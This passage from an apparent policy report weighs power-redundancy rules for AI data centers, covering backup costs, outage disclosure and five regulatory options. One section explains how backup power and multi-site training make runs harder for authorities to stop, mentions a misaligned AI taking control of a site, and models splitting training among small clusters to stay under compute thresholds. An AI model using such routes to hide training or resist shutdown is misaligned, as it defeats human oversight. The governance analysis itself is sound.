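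A rule could allow batteries instead of engines. But a four-hour battery already costs about 50% more than generators, so requiring at least 12 hours of backup would in practice favor diesel or gas.

The wording of a redundancy requirement also determines whether training sites can keep helping the grid by cutting their power use when asked. An operator can still agree to curtailment if the law requires certain equipment, but if it requires a minimum availability for the chips, every hour of curtailment counts against the operator. Ten ten-hour shutdowns a year would reduce a site's availability to 98.9% even if nothing broke.

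### Stopping a site that has its own power

Some people want governments to be able to pause AI training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal for global compute governance subtitled *Building the Pause Button*. For them, redundancy has a drawback not included in the calculations so far, because equipment that keeps a site running through an accident also keeps it running when someone outside cuts the power on purpose.

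| Arrangement | What happens to a training job if the utility disconnects the site |
|---|---|
| Grid supply, no backup | It stops at once |
| UPS only | It stops within minutes |
| UPS and generators | It can run for 12 to 48 hours on stored fuel, and longer with deliveries |
| Islanded site | Nothing, because there is no utility connection |
| Job on several sites that can continue without one | It slows down but keeps going |

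Forty-eight hours could be enough to finish a nearly complete training run, and is more than enough to send the latest checkpoint elsewhere.

How much this matters depends on whether other ways of stopping a site would work. A court or regulator can order a company to stop, and a company with staff and property in the country will usually obey. But *Who Can Say No?* (2026) finds that no single organization currently controls frontier AI, that an agreement among the laboratories does not bind them, and that nobody can slow them down. If the legal powers do not exist, a utility probably has no lawful ground to cut off a site either, so the missing law is a bigger obstacle than the generators.

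Cutting the power is also a poor way to stop training, because the job can resume from its last checkpoint when power returns. Suddenly removing hundreds of megawatts of demand can disturb the grid, and it would also stop any inference at the site. Sastry and colleagues warn that a remote off switch for chips could itself become a target for malicious people or even for a misaligned AI system, and so could a remote switch for a site's power. However, if an AI system had taken control of a site's software, people might need a physical way to stop it, and generators that start automatically would make that harder.

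Operators can largely resolve this conflict through design. Data halls often have an emergency power-off control that disconnects the UPS as well as the grid supply, so that firefighters can work safely. A rule that required more backup could also require a manual disconnect that cuts the chips off from every power source, leaves the pumps and monitors running, and is tested regularly. Only people who can enter the site could use it, but the same is true of shutting off generators and on-site power plants.

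Training over several sites makes outside control harder. Rahman notes that earlier work on governance listed "decreased shutdownability" among the risks of distributed training. He also cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov that found a developer could link 23 large data centers with 4,800 km of fiber for one run drawing 10 GW. If the software tolerated the loss of a site, an authority would have to stop most of the sites to stop the run, and those sites could be in several jurisdictions.

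Splitting training among clusters can also hide a training run. Rahman modeled a developer who has two years to finish a run and splits it among small clusters, each with no more than 16 H100-equivalents and an ordinary 100 Mbps internet connection.

| Training computation | Threshold it matches | Hardware cost | Equivalent run at a single site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Proposed international ban | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
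| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's law | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last column adjusts for the inefficiency of training this way, which grows quickly with scale. A model trained this way at the California threshold would be only about as good as one trained at a single site with a fifth of the computing power. These results come from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller published experiments. Rahman recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their computing power. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI.

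Requiring redundancy at large sites would probably not push developers to spread training over slow connections. Doing so makes training at the EU threshold cost about three times as much, while full redundancy adds about a tenth to the cost of a site. But if a government paid companies to make training continue through the loss of any site, it would be funding methods that make training harder to find and stop. Storing checkpoints at a second site mostly avoids this problem, because it preserves the work without keeping the job running.

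### Five options

A government that wanted to act could choose among at least five approaches. The costs below use the earlier prices and a site with 100,000 GPUs.

| Option | Whose loss it prevents | Yearly cost | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Only what companies choose to prevent | None | Nothing to check |
| Disclosure and outage reports | Nobody's directly, but it informs customers, investors and grid planners | Staff time | Compare with grid records and inspect after large outages |
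| Backup for safety and security systems only | Staff, and people whom a stolen model could harm | About $1.3 million | Cut the normal supply and see what stays on |
| Full redundancy for inference serving essential users | People who rely on those services | $0.5–0.6 million per MW for power equipment, about $20 million per MW for duplicate chips | Switch the service to its backup in a drill |
| Full redundancy for training | Mainly the operator, chip owner and developer | $55–62 million | Inspection, certification and live tests |

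Having no redundancy requirement works well where companies bear their own losses and can see the risks, but their customers cannot always see those risks. For example, nobody has published the cause of the Abilene outage, and the claim that some AI data centers have uptime near 80% comes from one unnamed person.

Disclosing outages would replace rumors with data. A useful report would give each outage's length, the power lost, the general cause and whether the backup worked. If 30 sites each had two outages a year, one year of reports would cover 60 outages, enough to estimate the average rate to within about 13% (one standard error). Pension funds and other large investors, which have trillions of dollars of exposure to frontier AI according to *Who Can Say No?*, would also learn how often the sites behind their investments fail.

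A Senate bill released on September 30, 2026, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would take the narrower step of requiring new reporting on data center load, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026). Load records don't show outages reliably, because a site that switches to its generators stops registering on the utility's meter while its chips keep working, and an islanded site has no utility meter. The critical infrastructure proposals would add incident reports, but the law they rely on covers cyber incidents, so the reports would not cover a frozen pipe.

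Disclosure also carries a risk. Sastry and colleagues warn that information collected by regulators can leak and attract spies. A public list of each site's single points of failure would help saboteurs, so operators could instead send the details to a regulator that publishes only totals and general causes.

**Backup for safety and security systems** costs little and addresses harm to people outside the company. Building codes already cover alarms and exit lighting, so a rule requiring it would mainly add access control, protection for stored models, monitoring equipment and enough cooling for a safe shutdown. Inspectors could check compliance in an afternoon by switching off the normal supply to those systems. The rule would have to say how long they must run. Simonovich and Beato write that most data centers aim for at least 12 hours of backup power and water, which could be a starting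 point. An outage of several days would require more fuel, but at 5% of the site's load, these systems could run for ten days on the fuel that would power the whole site for 12 hours.

**Full redundancy for essential inference** protects the public most directly, but someone has to decide which customers are essential. An AI provider may not know that a hospital depends on its model, especially if the hospital uses it through another company's software. Customers could register, or the lead agency that ARI proposes could draw up a list. Essential traffic is probably a small share of a provider's total, and the rule could apply only to that share.

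Training sites could supply the spare chips. Suppose an outage takes down 10,000 GPUs that serve essential users. Keeping another 10,000 idle would cost $210 million a year at the rental price. Taking them from a training job on 100,000 GPUs for one day would cost about $0.9 million, including the job's restart. The training site would need a copy of the model and enough network capacity, and regular drills would show whether the switch works. A law that required training to run without interruption would prevent training jobs from serving as this reserve.

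Requiring full redundancy for training would be the most expensive rule to comply with and the hardest to write. Newman suggests in *Standards as the Foundation for Responsible AI Data Center Development* that governments refer to industry standards in permits, procurement and certification instead of writing technical requirements themselves. The Tier Standard is an obvious candidate, but only the Uptime Institute certifies against it, so a law requiring it would let one private company decide which sites comply. Certifying the design would not be enough, because builders often depart from the drawings. The surest check is to cut the power to a working site, but if the backup fails, the restart costs the operator about $360,000.

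Such a rule would also change behavior mainly where it is least useful. At the prices given earlier, a full set of backup equipment and a second distribution path pay for themselves only if the supply is available less than about 97% of the time. Operators with a supply that poor already have good reason to buy the equipment or build elsewhere. The rule would make operators with a better supply spend more on preventing outages than the outages cost.
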